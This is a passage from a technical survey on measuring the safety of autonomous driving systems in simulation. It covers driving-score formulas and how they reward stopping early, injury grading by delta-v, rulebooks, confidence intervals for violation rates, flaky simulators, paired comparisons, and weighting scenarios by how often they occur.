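| 39% | 14.4 | 16.5 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 22.2 |

The formula treats collisions as if they built up smoothly. If they happened at exactly 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the route, stopping just before the second one would give the highest score in version 2.0, which is 24.

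Under the smooth formula, the best stopping point is always where the expected number of vehicle collisions reaches 1.96. A system with more than two expected collisions on a route can therefore raise its score by stopping early, and that number is easy to reach on a long route. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, calculated that on routes of about 10 kilometres, stopping early raises the score if infractions reduce it by more than 9.3 percent per kilometre, which is about one vehicle collision every 5 kilometres.

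They then tested it with their own driving system, TransFuser++, on CARLA's validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres. When the system kept driving, it completed 68.5 percent of the distance and scored 0.96. When they made it stop after about a kilometre, it completed 11.5 percent and scored 5.10, a fivefold increase even though the software drove no better. The top system on the official leaderboard at the time scored 6.9 and completed 18.1 percent of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all the good entries were stopping early, whether or not their developers intended it.

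The CARLA team said it changed the formula in March 2025 because of this strategy. Only the denominator of the new penalty is linear, so each further collision lowers the score by less than the one before, although the announcement calls the penalty itself linear. A system that has 50 vehicle collisions per full route scores 2.2 if it completes a tenth of the route and 2.8 if it completes all of it. Driving on therefore gains such a system little, but no longer lowers its score.

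Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, the normalised driving score, which multiplies route completion by the penalty for an average kilometre instead of the whole drive. If the five collisions happen on a 10-kilometre route, the system has half a collision per kilometre and a penalty of 0.6^0.5 = 0.77. It scores 77 if it finishes and 30 if it stops at 39 percent. To keep results in the old range, they made the factors much harsher, so that one vehicle collision per kilometre leaves 12 percent of the score instead of 60. *PlanT 2.0* uses this score for long routes and lists TransFuser++ at 4.94 when it keeps driving. Multiplying Zimmerlin and colleagues' averages gives about 2 for the version that stops.

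### Stopping at a blockage

The new formula still scores unsafe driving above safe driving in some situations. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road 40 percent of the way along a route, a car that stops and stays there scores 40. A car that forces its way past, hits one vehicle and then finishes without further infractions scores 100/1.7 = 58.8. If it hits a pedestrian instead, it still scores 50.

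In general, a car with a clean record gains by continuing from point x to the end as long as the infractions this causes have coefficients that add up to less than

(1 − x) / x.

At 40 percent of the route, the limit is 1.5, which allows two vehicle collisions. At 80 percent, it is 0.25, so a car that hits one vehicle in the last stretch scores 58.8, when it would have scored 80 by stopping. The value of avoiding a collision therefore depends on how much of the route is left, even though the remaining distance doesn't affect the harm to people in the other car.

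As a partial remedy, the leaderboard clears the way after four minutes in scenarios that could block the road indefinitely, and applies a coefficient of 0.4. A car that waits and then finishes scores 71.4, more than one that pushes through. But a car that waits motionless may reach the leaderboard's 180-second limit on inaction before the road is clear.

Normalising the score by distance makes the blockage problem worse. One vehicle collision on a 10-kilometre route is 0.1 collisions per kilometre, so with the original factors the car that forces its way past scores 95, while the one that stops still scores 40.

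### When the score and the success rate disagree

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) argued that long routes make the score too erratic for comparisons, so they used shorter routes in *Bench2Drive* to reduce the effect of multiplied penalties. The benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one scenario. With multiplied penalties, three runs that each complete 90 percent of a route score 90, 63 and 44.1 if they run no, one and two red lights respectively.

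They also report a success rate, which is the share of routes that the system completes in time and without any infraction. The two measures can rank systems differently:

| Driving system | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 39.42 | 10.00% |
| TCP-traj | 36.78 | 26.82% |

VAD has a higher driving score than TCP-traj, even though it drove only 22 of the 220 routes without a fault and TCP-traj drove 59. VAD scored higher because it earned more partial credit for routes that it left unfinished or drove with infractions. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a success rate because an average score can hide outright failures. But a success rate doesn't show how serious a failure was, because it counts a missed stop sign the same as a pedestrian's death.

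NAVSIM, the benchmark of four-second plans, combines verdicts and grades in one formula. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give it as

score = N · D · (5·progress + 5·TTC + 2·comfort) / 12.

N is the result of NAVSIM's fault rule for collisions, D is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves, and TTC is a pass-or-fail check on time to collision. Because N and D multiply the rest of the score, progress cannot make up for an at-fault collision with another vehicle.

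However, the formula gives no weight to driving in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that matched in everything NAVSIM scored, but one plan in each pair went against the traffic, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average scores differed by 0.00002. The second version of NAVSIM checks direction and multiplies the score by the result.

Such an omission matters more once developers train a system to raise the score. After this training, ReCogDrive-2B's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another model, NoRD, improved on both, so the decline is not inevitable. A pass-or-fail criterion can also leave something out, but readers can usually spot a missing rule in a short list more easily than a missing weight in a formula.

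### Grading by impact speed and injury

The most defensible way to grade collisions is by the harm they would do. Crash researchers commonly measure severity by delta-v, the change in a road user's speed during the impact. If two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ meet at a relative speed v and stay together afterwards, conservation of momentum gives

Δv₁ = v · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂).

When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary car of the same mass at 10 m/s, each has a delta-v of 5 m/s. If it hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at that speed, and the two briefly move together, the car's speed changes by only 0.5 m/s but the pedestrian's changes by 9.5 m/s. A tester who records delta-v only for the ego vehicle would therefore judge this collision to be minor.

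*Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes how researchers convert delta-v into a probability of injury. They fit a logistic curve to crash records,

P(injury) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β·Δv)),

with separate values of α and β for each level of injury, from minor to life-threatening, and for frontal and rear-end collisions. The point of contact matters too. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) represents each road user by three circles and gives each of the nine possible pairings its own severity weight.

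Testers then have to summarise severity over many runs. *CCFM* (2026), which presents a generator of dangerous scenarios, reports the collision rate and, for the runs that ended in a collision, the mean relative speed at impact. These two numbers can rank driving systems in opposite orders, as in this invented example with 1,000 runs of each system. The example assumes the probability of serious injury is 30 percent at a delta-v of 12 m/s, 10 percent at 9 m/s and zero at 1 m/s.

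| | System A | System B | System B after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10 at 12 m/s | 39 at 1 m/s, 1 at 9 m/s | 1 at 9 m/s |
| Violation rate | 1% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Mean delta-v per collision | 12 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 9 m/s |
| Expected serious injuries | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

System A has a lower violation rate than System B but a higher mean severity. If each collision involves one person at risk, System A would seriously injure 30 times as many people, so ranking the systems by violation rate gives the wrong order here. Mean severity can also mislead. The update to System B prevents 39 minor collisions and causes no new ones, yet the mean delta-v rises from 1.2 to 9 m/s because only the worst collision remains.

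The expected number of injuries avoids both errors because it includes every run and counts those without a collision as zero. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) calculates such an injury rate, treating a crash as a yes-or-no event and an injury as a probability that depends on delta-v. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) does the same for moderate-to-fatal injuries. The resulting grade is also a probability, and its weights come from crash records rather than a committee's judgment. Its accuracy depends on the simulated impact speeds and the injury curve, and a curve for car occupants does not measure the risk to pedestrians.

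Driving models that have fewer collisions often have less severe ones too, in which case both measures give the same ranking. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving models by letting copies of each model drive among one another. A model trained without human examples had 213 at-fault collisions in 10,000 test scenarios, with a highest delta-v of 14.80 m/s. A model that also learned from a small sample of human driving had 62, with a highest delta-v of 7.36 m/s.

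### Rulebooks

A weighted score always sets how much progress offsets a collision. A rulebook avoids this trade-off by ranking the rules in order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives a run a score of zero if the run obeys it and a higher score for a worse violation. If the rules form a single list, the better of two runs is the one with the smaller violation of the top rule, and the next rule matters only if they tie.

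At the blocked road, a rulebook that puts collisions above progress ranks the car that stops higher, whether it has completed 40 percent of the route or 1 percent. A car may also cross a double solid line to avoid a crash, because the rule against crossing it ranks lower. Censi and colleagues still graded the individual rules so that they would be useful when a car has to break one. Their rule against harming people measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still violates the rule less if it slows down.

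The order of the rules is a value judgement. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, avoiding collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault takes priority over avoiding those that are not, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Users can leave the order of some rules open, but then some pairs of runs cannot be ranked. A strict order also ignores the size of a difference. If one system has 100 collisions in a million runs and another has 101, the first ranks higher even if it rarely reaches its destination.

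*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) combines violations of a prioritized rulebook into a single error value. Each broken rule adds 2^m to the error, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. With four rules the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so within a single run, breaking the top rule outweighs breaking the other three together. When errors are averaged over runs, however, frequent violations of a low-priority rule can outweigh rare violations of a high-priority one. A system that breaks only the top rule, once in ten runs, averages 0.8, which is better than the 1.0 of a system that breaks only the lowest rule in every run.

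Their rulebook has 19 rules, with collisions and other safety-critical rules at the top and comfort at the bottom. They compared it with people's choices between pairs of driving trajectories, leaving out progress and comfort because of limits in the data. The rulebook agreed with 80.9 percent of the choices. Individual people agree with the majority about 84 percent of the time, so no rulebook could do much better. Some of the disagreements concerned responsibility. When pedestrians walked up close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving to keep a distance higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course.

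Chang and colleagues' tests also show that pass-or-fail verdicts barely distinguish two systems when both fail almost every run. They tested a rule-based planner and a learned driving model, searching for failures in near-accident scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists. The planner broke at least one rule in 99.3 percent of runs and the learned model in 96.5 percent. But their average error values, on a scale from 0 to 1, were further apart, at 0.470 for the planner and 0.252 for the learned model.

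### Matching the measure to the use

A tester searching for faults needs a graded score to guide the search, such as a temporal-logic margin. The score doesn't have to weigh infractions fairly as long as it leads to failures. The tester should still apply a pass-or-fail verdict to whatever the search finds, since a low score may come from jerky braking rather than a safety violation.

Graded scores can help rank driving systems that all fail often, but developers may tune their systems to a single number. A benchmark should publish the collision rate, the success rate, the count of each type of infraction and the version of the scoring formula alongside the score. Small differences in score mean little, since Zimmerlin and colleagues found that identical software could differ by more than a point between leaderboard entries when the top score was 6.9.

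A team can run the old and new versions of its software on the same test cases and compare the margins in each case, which shows a trend towards later braking before it causes a collision. The team should treat any new avoidable collision as a failure that no improvement elsewhere can offset. Otherwise, a release that hits a cyclist on one route could still pass because smoother braking on 500 others gives it a higher average score than its predecessor.

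A safety claim is about how likely an event is, so it needs pass-or-fail verdicts. An average driving score of 90 cannot support such a claim, because a system could get that score while hitting a pedestrian on every fifth route and driving the others perfectly. The tester should set the criterion before the runs begin and report separate rates for any contact and for collisions likely to cause injury.

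## Estimating a violation rate and its uncertainty

A violation rate is a count divided by a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change which driving system looks safer. Suppose a tester runs 100 different test cases once each, and the ego vehicle covers 150 kilometres in 5 hours of simulated time. Ten runs contain at least one violation, and there are 14 violations in total.

| Denominator | Rate | What it estimates |
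|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 of 100, or 10% | The chance that another run contains a violation |
| Test cases | 10 of 100, or 10% | The share of test cases that the system fails |
| Kilometres | 9.3 per 100 km | How often violations occur over a distance |
| Hours | 2.8 per hour | How often violations occur over time |

The rates per run and per test case agree here only because each test case has one run.

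An hourly rate is lower for slower driving. A system that commits the same 14 violations at half the speed takes ten hours, so its hourly rate halves. A rate per kilometre is lower for routes with long empty stretches. If the tester adds a kilometre of clear motorway to every route, the rate falls from 9.3 to 5.6 violations per 100 kilometres, although the system handles dangerous moments no better. A rate per run has neither problem, but it depends on how much happens in a run. It suits short test cases built around one event, such as a cut-in, while a rate per kilometre is easier to interpret for long drives through ordinary traffic.

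### Probabilities and event rates

The usual model for a rate per run is a series of Bernoulli trials. Each run either contains a violation or doesn't, the probability p is the same every time, and no run affects another. The test cases need not be equally hard. If the tester draws each one at random from the same logical scenario, every draw has the same chance of producing a hard case. (Whether hard cases are as common in the draw as on real roads is a separate matter.)

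Violations per kilometre or per hour have no upper limit, so they need a different model, usually a Poisson process. It assumes that violations occur independently of one another at a constant average rate λ. The probability of exactly k violations over a distance d is

P(N = k) = e^(−λd) · (λd)^k / k!,

and a run of length L contains at least one violation with probability 1 − e^(−λL). In the example, λ is 14/150 = 0.093 per kilometre and each run is 1.5 kilometres long, which gives 13 percent. The model therefore predicts 13 runs with a violation, and the tester found 10. That gap could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if a collision tends to set off further violations in the same run. The tester can restore independence by counting only the first violation in each run and only the distance driven up to it.

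Zhao and colleagues point out that the assumptions of a constant rate and independent events may not hold in practice, for instance because developers update the software. A tester should therefore not report a single interval for pooled runs from two software versions. Zhao and colleagues also note that a trial can be a trip, a mission or a scenario, as long as the tester can justify the assumptions for that unit.

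### How far to trust 10 violations in 100 runs

If the tester drew another 100 test cases, the count might be 7 or 14. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true probability in about 95 of every 100 such experiments. The Wilson interval works well for violation rates because it remains sensible when violations are rare. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂ = k/n, where the standard error comes from p itself:

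|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

| Violations | Runs | Violation rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

Ten times as many runs make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 4.1 to 15.9 percent for 10 violations in 100 runs. For no violations in 100 runs, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero.

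When there are no violations, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. A hundred clean runs therefore still allow a violation probability of about 3 percent. (The Wilson limit is 3.7 percent because it leaves 2.5 percent for error on each side, whereas the rule of three puts all 5 percent on one side.) The same rule works for distance, so 150 kilometres without a violation allow up to 2 per 100 kilometres. To support a claim of less than one violation in 1,000 runs, a tester needs 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 if one of them contains a violation.

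Confidence intervals on published benchmark results are often wider than the differences between the top systems. *MOVER* (2026), which presents a driving model, lists a success rate of 78.18 percent (172 of 220 CARLA routes) for one version of the ResWorld model. If the routes are treated as a sample of similar ones, the Wilson interval runs from 72 to 83 percent.

### Telling 10 percent from 8 percent

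Suppose a new software version reduces the violation rate from 10 to 8 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the 5 percent significance level, the tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08, that is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200.

| Old rate | New rate | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|---|
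| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |

Few research groups have enough computing time for 6,400 runs. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes per CARLA scenario. At that speed, the runs would take one machine nearly two months.

### Why runs of one test case disagree

Runs of the same test case can give different traces, even though the test case fixes every parameter. The notes for CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018) described experiments in the simulator as "reproducible, but not entirely deterministic". Software testers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything.

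The game engines on which many simulators run cause part of this variation. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, explain that a game engine calculates motion in small physics steps, and that many games set the length of each step by how long the previous image took to draw. A busy computer therefore produces different step lengths and slightly different motion. Engines also divide calculations among several processors, which may finish in a different order each time. Rounding errors, which are often blamed too, cause variation only if something else changes the order of operations, because the same operations in the same order produce the same errors.

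Chance and colleagues repeated scenarios with cars and pedestrians in CARLA and found that positions varied by up to 59 centimetres from the average, enough to turn a pass with 30 centimetres of clearance into a collision. The deviation stayed within 1 centimetre only when they kept the computer's load at 75 percent or below and ended each run at the first vehicle collision.

Timing between programs also matters, because the driving system usually runs separately from the simulator and a braking command that arrives one step late changes the rest of the run. Simulators offer a synchronous mode that waits for the driving system, but this doesn't remove every delay. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, list as sources of delay the software that passes messages between components and the varying time that neural networks take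 to compute an answer.

Other variation is deliberate. A simulated lidar may drop some of its points at random, and other drivers may choose their actions at random. The tester can make this randomness repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. A fixed seed helps with debugging, but for estimating a rate it is better to use a new seed for each run and record it, because a fixed seed repeats the same random sensor noise and traffic in every run.

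In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. On 96 routes (43.6 percent), the number of infractions of some type changed between runs. This happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, with a different driving system. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the traces had diverged by the third set of sensor data, which suggests that the differences come from how the simulator sets up the scene.

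One of their least stable scenarios is a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, which had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car pulls ahead, cuts in and causes a severe crash that ends the ego vehicle's drive. In another, the other car is still behind the ego vehicle when it changes lanes, and the ego vehicle recovers from a milder collision and finishes the route. Both runs contain a collision, so both fail under a collision criterion. The share of routes whose pass-or-fail verdict changes between runs may therefore be lower than 43.6 percent.

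### Amini and colleagues' study of unreliable simulators

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) directly measured changes of verdict between runs of the same test. They studied five combinations of simulator (CARLA or BeamNG), driving system and type of test. For each combination they generated 1,000 random test cases (100 for the slow Transfuser system) and ran each one ten times. They fixed the random seeds where they could and ran both simulators in synchronous mode. A run failed the distance criteria if the ego vehicle came within half a metre of another car, a static object or the sidewalk.

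The table gives the share of test cases that passed in some runs and failed in others.

| Simulator and driving system | Keeping in lane | Distance to cars | Distance to objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
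| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty one-lane road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

Two of the researchers then watched recordings of 40 unstable test cases from CARLA. Only one showed something physically impossible, a street that disappeared from under the car. The others included plausible differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Amini and colleagues therefore advise against discarding unstable test cases.

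The study does not establish the causes. The neural networks gave identical outputs for identical inputs, so Amini and colleagues suspect the simulators or the exchange of data between simulator and driving system. They attribute Pylot's steadier lane-keeping, compared with Transfuser's, to its modular design, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

Earlier figures were lower because the tests were simpler. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2023) tested lane-keeping on flat roads in sunny weather for their tool SDC-Scissor. They found 1 to 5 percent of test cases unstable, depending on the definition of a failure, and removed them from the data. This result is consistent with the 0.9 percent that Amini and colleagues found on an empty road, but it is weak evidence about tests with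 traffic.

Repeating tests on one computer may also miss instability that appears on another. In ordinary software, *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had labelled flaky, and only 62 gave mixed results on the new hardware. Simulations that depend on processor load may well behave the same way.

### Three ways to count a test case with mixed results

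If a test case fails in three runs out of ten, the tester can count it as a failure because it failed at least once, as a pass because most runs passed, or as 0.3 of a failure. The choice matters most when many cases pass in some runs and fail in others.

Suppose that of 100 test cases, 80 never fail, 8 fail with a probability of 10 percent, 4 with 30 percent, 3 with 60 percent, and 5 always fail. The expected violation rate depends on the convention and on the number of runs:

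| Runs of each test case | Any failure | Majority of runs | Per-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| 9 | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Very many | 20.0% | 8.0% | 8.8% |

The any-failure rate rises with every extra run even though the driving stays the same, so it allows a fair comparison only between systems with equal numbers of runs. It is still useful for finding faults, since a crash in one run out of ten may reveal a defect. A majority vote hides serious risks, because a system that hits a pedestrian in four runs out of ten passes the test case. Only the per-run average estimates the probability that a new run will contain a violation, so it is the best choice for a violation rate. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) averages driving scores in this way, over nine evaluations of each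 trained model. Removing the 15 unstable cases, as Birchler and colleagues did with theirs, would leave 5 failures in 85 cases, or 5.9 percent.

Amini and colleagues' results for Pylot show a larger effect. When each of 1,000 test cases was run once, Pylot came too close to another car in 19. When each was run ten times, it did so at least once in 66, so the rate rose from 1.9 to 6.6 percent. If these are the same 1,000 test cases in which 64 verdicts changed between runs, only two failed every time. The figures for CARLA's built-in driver are inconsistent. No test cases failed with one run and 645 failed with ten, which would make hundreds of cases unstable, but the study lists only 66.

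### Why repeats don't replace new test cases

A thousand runs give a narrow interval if they are independent. Ten runs of the same test case are not, because an easy case tends to pass every time and a hard one to fail every time. The correlation within cases, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if the verdict has nothing to do with the test case and 1 if all runs of a case agree. With m runs of each case and N runs in total, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information is

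N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, 100 cases run ten times each are equivalent to 1,000 / 9.1, or about 110, independent runs. If the violation rate is 10 percent, the interval is about 5.7 to 17.0 percent, instead of the 8.3 to 12.0 percent obtained by treating all 1,000 runs as independent. Even unlimited repeats of the same 100 cases would be equivalent to only 100 / 0.9, or about 111, independent runs. Running 1,000 different cases once each takes the same computing time as running 100 cases ten times and gives the narrower interval.

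Unstable simulators lower the correlation, but often not by much. In the invented batch of 100 cases above, ρ is the variance of the failure probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average, 8.8 percent. This makes ρ 0.72, so a thousand runs give about as much information as 134 independent ones.

This also weakens the U-turn result described earlier, in which Autoware with emergency braking had no collisions in 30 runs, because those runs were ten test cases repeated three times each. Thirty independent runs without a collision would put the upper limit on the collision rate at about 10 percent. If the three runs of each case always agree, the evidence is equivalent to only ten runs, and the limit rises to 26 percent. Even that limit assumes the ten cases are a random sample.

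Runs that aren't repeats can also be related. *MOVER* compares 29 collisions by one model with 18 by another, among 15,357 checks of planned paths. Treating the collisions as independent gives a p-value of 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference. The paper adds that the evidence is even weaker because one plan can collide at several of the times checked and consecutive plans come from the same scene.

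If a claim is about a training method rather than one finished model, each trained model counts as one independent observation. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) drives each model 60 times in every test town but calculates its confidence intervals from one average per model, so three models driven 60 times each count as three observations, not 180.

Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether an engineer can reproduce a failure, getting a more precise result for the particular routes in a fixed benchmark, and measuring how unstable the simulator is. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. If few verdicts change between runs, the tester can spend the rest of the time on new test cases.

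### Comparing two systems on the same test cases

Two driving systems can face the same test cases, and the tester can then compare them case by case. Suppose systems A and B each run the same 1,000 cases once:

| | B passes | B commits a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 890 | 10 |
| A commits a violation | 30 | 70 |

A's violation rate is 10 percent and B's is 8 percent. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of 0.12, which is inconclusive. McNemar's test uses only the 40 cases in which the verdicts differ, of which 30 went against A and 10 against B. If the systems were equally safe, each of these cases would be equally likely to go against either one, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 0.002. This is strong evidence that B is safer.

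Pairing helps because most of the uncertainty in a violation rate comes from which cases the tester drew, and both systems run the same cases. With this much agreement between the systems, about 780 shared test cases would be enough to distinguish a violation rate of 10 percent from one of 8 percent, instead of 3,200 for each system without pairing. If A and B failed on unrelated cases, pairing would not reduce the number of cases each system needs.

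An unstable simulator adds differences between test results that the driving software did not cause. In the invented batch of 100 test cases, two runs of the same driving system would give different verdicts on 4.6 cases on average. According to the *FAQ* of the driving project LEAD, the same trained model's driving score typically varies by 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive and by 5 to 7 points on Longest6 v2, a benchmark with longer routes. A tester can measure this variation by comparing repeated runs of one system before comparing that system with another.

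The same caution applies when the system stays fixed and the input changes. *Language2Drive* (2026) tests whether driving models still follow an instruction when it is reworded, and counts how often the outcome changes. It reports that with one seed it cannot separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs.

When each case has several runs, McNemar's test no longer applies directly. The tester can instead calculate the difference in the share of failed runs for each case, then draw 1,000 cases at random with replacement from the original 1,000, keeping all runs of a case together, and record the average difference. After several thousand repetitions of the draw, the range containing the middle 95 percent of these averages is a 95 percent confidence interval that accounts for correlation between runs of the same case.

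### What a report must state

Readers can check a violation rate only if the report gives:

- the violation criterion with its thresholds
- the number of violations and the denominator, not just a percentage
- how the tester chose the test cases
- the number of runs of each case and the rule for mixed results
- the confidence interval, and whether it allows for repeated runs
- the versions of the simulator and driving system, the time step, the seeds and the hardware
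- how many runs crashed or were left out, and why.

Missing runs can change a result. If 40 of 1,000 planned runs end because the simulator crashes, and 80 of the other 960 contain a violation, the rate among completed runs is 8.3 percent. The rate for all 1,000 could have been from 8 to 12 percent, depending on what would have happened in the missing runs. The simulator may also crash more often in heavy traffic, where violations are more likely.

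The tester can make this easier to check by publishing a file with one row for each test case, giving the number of runs and the number with a violation. Other researchers can then apply a different rule for mixed results, recalculate the interval, or run their own system on the same cases and compare the two systems case by case.

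## How the choice of test cases changes the rate

The way a tester chooses test cases can change the violation rate far more than chance does. The same software can fail in under 1 percent of one set of test cases and over 10 percent of another, so the rate describes the driving system and the test cases together. A confidence interval doesn't account for this difference, because it only covers the variation expected if the tester drew more cases in the same way.

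### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

Most readers of a violation rate want to know how often the vehicle would fail in use. Zhao and colleagues define this as the probability of failure per scenario. It is the chance that the driving system fails in one scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution:

θ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx.

Here x is a test case, I(x) is 1 if the system fails it and 0 if it passes, and Op(x) is how often that situation occurs in use. Nobody can calculate this integral directly, but a tester can divide the scenarios into n logical scenarios and add up the results:

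θ = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + … + θₙ·Opₙ,

where θᵢ is the violation rate within type i and Opᵢ is that type's share of all scenarios in use. With three invented types, the sum looks like this:

| Logical scenario | Frequency in use | Violation rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Cut-in | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| Pedestrian stepping out from behind a van | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
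| All scenarios | 100% | | 0.57% |

A tester who runs equal numbers of each type gets a violation rate of 10.7 percent, the average of 0.1, 2 and 30 percent. That is 19 times the rate in use, even though the vehicle drives the same way.

The weighting can also change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose a second system has violation rates of 0.8, 2 and 10 percent in the three types of situation. With equal weights, its overall rate is 4.3 percent, less than half the first system's. In use, its rate is 1.0 percent, nearly twice the first system's, because it fails more often in the situation that makes up most driving.

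The violation rate also depends on how often each variant of a scenario type is tested. Real drivers rarely cut in 5 metres ahead of another car, so a tester who draws the gap evenly from a range of 5 to 60 metres will overstate the violation rate for cut-ins. Zhao and colleagues note that testers normally replace the natural frequencies within a logical scenario with a distribution they expect to be more efficient.

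Few testers know the operational distribution well. If pedestrians step out in 2 percent of scenarios instead of 1 percent, and car-following makes up 89 percent, the rate in use rises from 0.57 to 0.87 percent. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* that the data needed to estimate such frequencies are difficult and expensive to collect. They propose measuring what share of all possible scenarios is dangerous, without weighting them by frequency, and argue that this ranks very safe vehicles in approximately the same order as crash rates do.

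However, that share depends on where the tester ends each range. If a system crashes in cut-ins with an initial gap below 16 metres, the dangerous share of a range from 5 to 60 metres is 20 percent. Extending the range to 115 metres halves the share to 10 percent.

### Test cases that are too easy

Some test cases give the same result for a careful driver and a careless one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ego vehicle that joins a main road without slowing down or looking. Another car approaches the merge point at the same speed, and the two collide only if both are within 5 metres of that point at the same time. This can happen only if their starting distances from the merge point differ by no more than 10 metres.

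If the tester draws both starting distances evenly between 0 and 100 metres, the cars come that close in only 19 percent of test cases. The ego vehicle passes the other 81 percent by luck. Li and colleagues therefore want every test case to force a reaction, so that a vehicle that keeps its original speed fails. This makes a pass more informative, but the test set then contains a smaller share of easy scenarios than real driving does, so its violation rate will be higher than the rate in use.

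### Tests designed to find failures

Search tools produce test cases that are even less like ordinary traffic. A genetic algorithm, for example, takes two test cases in which the ego vehicle came close to a crash, combines their parameter values and keeps the result if it is more dangerous. Other tools use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which movements of the surrounding cars lead to failures. The violation rate in these tests therefore depends on how well the tool finds failures as well as how well the system drives. Many of the failures may not be the driving system's fault. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that attributed 151 of 192 accidents found by AV-Fuzzer to other vehicles.

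In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) measured how much the testing tool affects the violation rate. They trained three surrounding cars to work together to enclose the ego vehicle. Once one of these cars gets close enough, a fixed rule takes over and makes it brake or cut in, for example. They compared this with three simpler ways of controlling the same number of cars: random manoeuvres, a genetic algorithm, and cars trained separately. All four methods tested the same rule-based driving system on four-lane roads in the MetaDrive simulator. Each figure is an average over five batches of 200 runs.

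| Road | Random manoeuvres | Genetic algorithm | Cars trained separately | MARL-OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
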